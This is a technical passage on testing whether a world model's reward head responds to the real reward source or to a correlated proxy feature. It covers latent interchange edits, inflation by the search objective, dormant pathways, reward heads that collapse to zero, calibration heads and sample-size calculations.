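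Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 language models and 90 tasks, starting with the last state before the output. Replacing that state must have exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, because nothing else reaches the output. In 1,124 cases, editing along some direction could clearly exceed this effect, and distributed alignment search with its usual cross-entropy loss exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole state, depending on the model. They then changed only the loss, to the squared difference from the effect of replacing the whole state, and the search ended a median of 3.0% away from that effect when started from the same directions. This is strong evidence that the cross-entropy loss produced most of the excess.

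Earlier in the network, editing along the learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in the six smallest models. At 4,300 sites, the edit had a significant positive effect even though the whole-state swap did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

A reward head that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of rewards limits one form of this inflation. Cross-entropy is lowest when all the probability is on the label, so pushing the prediction past the label doesn't improve the search's score. But the label comes from the tester's hypothesis. If the head's own output for the source is far from the label, any direction that moves the output to the label still improves the score, including one that works through a dormant pathway.

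### The whole-state swap as the reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of the whole-state swap at the same place, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about that part of the state.
3. If the whole-state swap has no clear positive effect and the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses that part of the state.

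For a DreamerV3-style head, the first step needs no separate swap when the edit comes immediately before the prediction, because swapping the whole state there gives the head's ordinary prediction for the source. If the head predicts 0.05 for a coin alone and an edit along a learned direction gives 0.90 with the same source, the edit has raised the prediction 0.85 above what the network itself gives for that source. When the edit comes several steps earlier, the tester has to run the whole-state swap and measure its effect.

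When she edits only one part of the latent state, she needs to adjust the reference again. Tanyel and Ayvaz swap the part alone and together with one other part, and use whichever comparison shows the larger effect. For the memory $h$, she would measure the effect of swapping $h$ alone and the effect that $h$ adds when the stochastic part $z$ also comes from the source. Otherwise she might underestimate the effect of $h$ because the head needs both parts to agree.

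An edit can still give a wrong answer when the ratio is 1 or less. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect on an ordinary pair as the whole swap. The coin in the first invented case would also pass this check, since the whole swap and the shift both move the prediction by 1.00. In both cases, the comparison reveals the error only when the source has a coin and no wall.

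### What carries over to reward heads

Nearly all the experimental evidence here comes from language models. The tests by Liu and Chen and by Tanyel and Ayvaz measure a preference between words, but a reward head outputs a predicted reward, often from a recurrent state.

A direction from data in which coin and wall are correlated mixes the two in any network, and the theorem about coordinate swaps applies to any set of vectors, whatever produced them. The additivity rule is exact for a linear head but approximate for a head with hidden layers, and the approximation gets worse as the edit gets larger. The tester can check the rule by swapping the part and the remainder separately, adding the two effects, and comparing the sum with the effect of the whole-state swap.

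How often reward heads contain dormant pathways, and whether a search tends to find them, are empirical questions. The distance and clamping tests may also give different scores in a small head than in a language model. A linear head has no hidden units, so the clamping test can't be used if the edit comes immediately before the head. A head with one or two hidden layers is small enough for the tester to record every unit, which should make unusual activity easier to see than in a language model.

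She can measure this on her own agent by planting a pathway in a copy of the head. She adds a hidden unit that is inactive on all recorded states, including those from the four cells, and connects it to the reward output. She confirms that the ordinary predictions have not changed, then runs her latent edits and sees which checks flag the edits that depend on the new unit. If a check misses the planted pathway, it gives little reassurance about natural ones.

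Language-model reward models are the closest case with published tools. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for models whose reward is a weighted sum of the final internal state plus a constant. One function swaps a component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response and measures the change in reward. Another measures how far the edited state lies from natural ones, and labels a distant edit harmless if the reward changes little and pernicious if it changes a lot.

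The planted-pathway results give reason to distrust that label. An edit that acts through the wrong mechanism can stay close to natural states and never trigger the flag, and a correct edit of the coin should also produce a large change in reward.

Nadaf also ranked each model's components by importance in two ways, using about 695 pairs of responses for each of two reward models. One ranking used each component's contribution to the weighted sum, and the other used the change in reward when the component was swapped. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, so the contributions did not predict the causal effects. The two measures are identical for an edit made directly before a linear head, so the disagreement must arise in the layers before the head. A tester who edits an earlier layer should therefore measure the effect by running the network.

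### Errors, symptoms and checks

| Error | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The coin direction comes from data in which coin and wall occur together | The latent edit gives nearly the full reward, but a coin alone in the game gives almost none | Average within the four cells first, and compare the result with the environment edit |
| The encoder never fills the edited coordinate | The head responds to the latent edit, but the coordinate has the same value with and without a coin | Measure how much the coordinate varies across the four cells |
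| The edit activates a dormant pathway | The swap gives a high reward for a source to which the head itself gives a low one | Use coin-only sources, and repeat the swap without the disconnected part of the direction |
| The edited state activates head units outside their ordinary range | The prediction falls when the tester clamps those units | Clamp to ranges that include environment-edited levels; a small loss suggests a harmless departure, though it cannot rule out unusual combinations |
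| The edit uses an unusual combination of ordinary values | Often none in any single unit | Project onto nearby natural states before clamping, and give more weight to the environment edit, since no latent check is reliable here |
| Two parts of the state normally cancel, and the edit changes only one | Swapping one part changes the prediction, but swapping both does not | Swap larger groups of coordinates together |
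| The search objective inflates the effect | The learned direction has more effect than the whole-state swap | Report the ratio of the two, and retrain with the whole-state effect as the target |

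## Judging the head from the results

Test results support one of five conclusions: the head responds to the reward source, to the proxy feature, to both together, or to neither, or the test is inconclusive. The rules below are recommendations, not an established standard.

With the full reward scaled to 1, a head that works on ordinary play predicts about 1 at the end of a level, where coin and wall occur together, and about 0 on plain ground. Judging the head therefore depends mostly on its predictions in the other two cells of the four-cell design, coin alone and wall alone.

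The tester should also remove both the coin and the wall from the end of a level and leave everything else in place. The head might be responding to the lack of platforms further right. If so, it would still predict 1 at the end wall when only the coin is deleted, and without this extra test she would wrongly conclude that it responds to the wall.

| Verdict | Coin alone | Wall alone, at the end of a level | End of a level, both removed | Latent edits on plain ground |
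|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed to the source | 1 | 0 | 0 | Adding the coin's direction gives 1, the wall's gives 0 |
| Keyed to the proxy | 0 | 1 | 0 | Adding the wall's direction gives 1, the coin's gives 0 |
| Keyed to both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only adding both directions gives 1 |
| Keyed to neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | Adding either or both gives 0 |

Real predictions will not be exactly 0 or 1, so the tester should set boundaries before she sees any results. One reasonable choice is to count a cell as near 1 if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.8, and near 0 if the whole interval lies below 0.2. If an interval crosses a boundary, the verdict is undecided. An interval from 0.45 to 0.55 is precise enough to show that the head responds in part. If coin alone and wall alone both give 0.5, the head weighs the two features equally. If both give 1, either feature is enough. Such heads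 also use both features, but the report should give the cell averages, since a policy trained on one kind of head would face different errors from a policy trained on the other.

Leaving some cases unclassified has a precedent. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, studied errors in the total reward that world models predict for Atari games. They replaced parts of an imagined future with the real images and measured how much of the error disappeared. If replacing the steps around rewards and episode endings removed over 20 percentage points more of the error than replacing all the other steps, they attributed the failure to those events. If it removed over 20 points less, they attributed the failure to the other steps. They left six of the 44 model-game combinations unclassified because the difference fell between these thresholds.

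### When environment and latent edits disagree

The verdict on the head should be based on the environment result, provided its placebos show no effect, because this result shows what the agent will predict on a real level. The latent result then helps explain where the response arises.

If putting a coin in the game has no effect on the head's output but adding the coin's direction to the latent state does, the encoder may not record the coin, or the latent edit may have one of the errors in the earlier table. Neither possibility changes the verdict.

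The opposite disagreement, in which editing the coin in the game changes the prediction but the latent edit does not, is harder to resolve. The chosen directions may miss part of the coin's representation, such as a second copy in the agent's memory, or the environment edit may have changed something besides the coin. A whole-state swap, which Liu and Chen required before interpreting any smaller edit, helps resolve this. If the swap reproduces the head's own prediction and the smaller edit does not, the directions are incomplete.

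### Heads that predict no reward at all

A head that outputs 0 everywhere looks insensitive to every feature, because no edit changes its prediction. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, found a similar problem in DreamerV3. They compared the reward head's predictions with the true rewards in four environments where large rewards are rare, and the head missed many of the large rewards, including most of those in Crafter. In RoboDesk, where a simulated arm has to complete a series of tasks, the head did not reliably predict the reward for the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first.

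Their explanation is that predicting a reward at slightly the wrong time gives a higher loss than predicting no reward. With squared error, predicting a reward of 1 one step late adds a loss of 1 at both the true step and the wrong step, for a total of 2. Predicting 0 throughout gives a total of only 1. This explanation is slightly too simple, because if the head's input leaves the reward equally likely at each of five steps, predicting 0.2 at each gives the lowest expected loss, a total of 0.8. DreamerV3's head learns probabilities instead of minimising squared error, but its average prediction under the same uncertainty would also be 0.2. A tester who looked only at the peak could mistake this for no prediction.

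Summing the predicted reward around the event helps. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) sums it over the true step and the steps on either side, which would give 0.6 in this example.

Lee and colleagues also tested other explanations in RoboDesk. Showing the network more sequences with rare rewards helped, but the agent learned more slowly than with their method. Making the head larger had almost no effect, and two other loss functions did not solve the problem.

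DreamSmooth, a method by Lee and colleagues, spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before training. In Crafter, it improved the prediction rate for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. A reward counted as predicted if the head's output exceeded half of the training target at that step. However, two of the three kinds of smoothing lowered the agent's performance in Crafter, and they suspect that the head had started to predict rewards that never came.

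Smoothing also changes what a correct prediction is. With the Gaussian setting they used, a reward of 1 in mid-episode becomes a hump that peaks at about 0.13 and begins several steps before the reward occurs. A tester has to compare the head's predictions with these smoothed rewards, because if she expected 1 on contact and 0 for a near miss, she would wrongly reject a head that had learned its targets perfectly.

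Later work suggests that the problem has not gone away, though it is not universal:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, argue that reward models trained on rare rewards tend to collapse towards zero. They show two recent methods making nearly flat predictions along a successful robot trajectory. This is weak evidence by itself, since a correct prediction of a rare reward is also flat until the task succeeds.
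- *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports that winning episodes were rare early in training and that the model took longer to learn from them. The remedy was to give rarer outcomes more weight in the loss.
- Liu and Tang checked their Atari results with the world models' own reward heads. In 25 combinations of model and game, the head read rewards reliably from real images.

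None of these studies repeats the Crafter count on a newer agent, so it is hard to say how common the fault is now. A poor score does not show that an agent has the fault, because insufficient exploration could also lower the score, even if the reward head were perfect. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) attributes the weakness of DreamerV3 and similar agents on rare rewards to insufficient exploration.

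The tester should first check the head on unedited states. Overall accuracy is useless for this, because a head that always predicts 0 is right on 99.5% of steps in a 200-step episode with one reward. The tester should instead measure precision, the share of predicted rewards that are real, and recall, the share of real rewards that the head predicts, and combine them into their harmonic mean, F1. Before using a separate network to read rewards from images, Liu and Tang required it to reach an F1 of 0.90 on newly collected games. The same threshold would be sensible for a reward head. If the head falls short of it, the test is inconclusive, whatever the edited cells show.

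Even if the head passes, the world model may leave the reward event out of imagined play, and a head that reads the imagined images would then have nothing to respond to. One of Liu and Tang's models, trained on the Atari game Freeway, reproduced only 9.1% of reward events at the right step. Allowing an error of up to eight steps raised this to 15.3%, so most of the other events were absent rather than late.

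Once the head has passed, a prediction that stays about the same when the coin is removed is evidence that the head does not respond to the coin, provided the edit reached the network's input and the confidence interval for the change is narrow. A wide interval that includes 0 is also compatible with a large effect.

### Heads that fail on unfamiliar images

Most training steps have a reward of 0, so a network may well default to a prediction near 0 when it does not process an edited image correctly. It would then output about 0 for the coin alone and about 0 for the wall alone, just as a head that responds only to the two together would. The conclusion that the head responds only to the combination therefore needs the best controls. The conclusion that it responds to the coin is safer in this respect, because a network that defaults to 0 would not predict 1 for a coin in an unusual place.

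Two controls separate the explanations. The first is a placebo, such as moving a crate. The second is an edit that moves the coin and the wall together, so that the picture is new but the pairing is the same as in training. The following numbers are invented:

| State | Head that needs the wall | Network that fails on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, coin and wall at the end | 0.96 | 0.96 |
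| Coin moved to the middle, no wall | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Coin and wall both moved to the middle | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Coin and wall at the end, nearby crate moved | 0.94 | 0.35 |

The second row is the same in both columns, so moving the coin alone can't distinguish the two cases. Restoring the wall restores the prediction in the left column, while in the right column the prediction falls even when the tester moves a crate.

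Sometimes the crate has no effect, but moving the coin and wall together still lowers the prediction. Either the head responds to something else at the end of the level, or the encoder handles crates but not walls in unusual places. Training a new head on the frozen encoder, as described earlier, can distinguish these explanations. If the encoder represents both the coin and the wall, the tester should look for another feature that the original head uses.

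### Calibrating on heads with a known answer

Before trusting her procedure, a tester should run it on two heads for which she already knows the correct verdict. She trains both on levels where the coin and the wall occur independently. The first head's target is the true reward, and the second's is 10 when the player reaches the wall and 0 otherwise. On ordinary levels the two targets would be the same, so the heads would receive identical training.

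This recommendation for reward heads has a precedent in image classification. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built classifiers with known faults to see whether popular explanation methods would find them. They added a tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, such as X-rays of hands from the youngest patients. To confirm that a classifier relied on the added signal, they put the signal into images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as faulty if over 85% of these images switched to the class that had the signal in training, and as normal if below 10% switched for every signal and class.

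The study included classifiers that used a particular signal and classifiers that did not, so it could measure both misses and false alarms. Methods that highlight important pixels sometimes indicated reliance on a signal that the classifier did not use. None of the methods reliably exposed a fault when the user did not know which signal to look for.

The tester must check the calibration heads themselves, because planting a correlation in the training data does not guarantee that the model relies on it, as *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) points out. The same work leaves out evaluations that use the kind of edited image a model was trained on, because the results are often skewed. Calibration heads have the same problem, since levels with coins but no walls are closer to their training data than to the original head's. The tester should keep some kinds of edit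 out of their training and treat their results as an optimistic estimate of how well her procedure works.

A procedure can also avoid false alarms but miss much of what it should detect. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an audit that looks for irrelevant criteria in data on people's preferences. The audit detected a planted token in both forms tested and flagged none of 112 genuine quality criteria. But its statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 criteria known to be irrelevant, and detecting the other 62 depended on a blind judgement of what each criterion measured.

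Testing the procedure on two calibration heads can show that it is broken, but not that its error rate is low. Even if it gave ten correct verdicts out of ten, its error rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### How many pairs, levels and seeds

The number of matched pairs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, $\delta$, and on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the differences within pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a formula of this kind for comparing language models. Suppose a tester wants to detect an effect of 0.1 when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. She accepts a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (its power). Then

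$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.3^2}{0.1^2} \approx 71$$

where the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. A t-test, which allows for having to estimate the standard deviation, needs about two more pairs. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take four times as many, about 283.

With 71 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. If removing the wall lowers the prediction by 0.05, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12. She can say that any effect of the wall is below 0.2, but she can't claim that there is one.

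Pairing greatly reduces the number of levels needed, because the variance of a difference shrinks when the two predictions rise and fall together, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. If predictions in each cell had a standard deviation of 0.4 across levels, an unpaired comparison would need about 252 levels per cell to match the 71 pairs.

The formula assumes independent pairs, and pairs from the same level are not independent. They share scenery, obstacles and often the same approach to the coin, so if the encoder misreads one, it will probably misread the others. With $m$ pairs per level and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

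$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten pairs per level and a correlation of 0.5 between pairs from the same level, the tester needs 5.5 times as many pairs, or about 390 from 39 levels. Taking one pair from each of 71 levels requires fewer pairs. Repeated random samples of DreamerV3's latent state for one pair do not count as independent pairs either. Treating correlated results as independent makes the standard error look too small, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a correction for this. The simplest solution is to average within each level and analyse the level averages.

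Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely. With five irrelevant features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% if the tests are independent. Holm's correction, which the same library provides, keeps the overall chance at or below 5%.

However many levels she uses, the result describes one trained head, which is enough if the question is only about that head. A claim about the training method requires several heads trained from different random seeds, since runs of the same method can end differently. Liu and Chen treated each trained model as one observation, no matter how many test cases it had, and required it to succeed on at least 80% of them. On the trajectories without collisions, their three new models reached 87%, 100% and 71%. Pooling the cases would have given an average of about 86% and hidden the third model's failure.

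If heads trained from five different seeds all responded to the wall, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method produces such heads more than about 55% of the time. A few seeds can show that a fault recurs, but they give a poor estimate of how often.

### What a pass covers

A head passes only for the features and ranges that the tester edited. If she moved the coin between 20% and 80% of the way along the level, the result does not cover a coin beside the starting point, a coin of another colour, or a feature she never thought to separate from the coin. Small responses inside the tested range can also become large outside it, as the spinning robot arm showed.

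Liu and Chen limit their claims to specified starting states and specified kinds, sizes and timings of edits. A verdict on a reward head should include the same details, along with the version of the network tested and whether the states were observed or imagined. It should also separate the head's response from any claim about harm to the policy, because some changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged.
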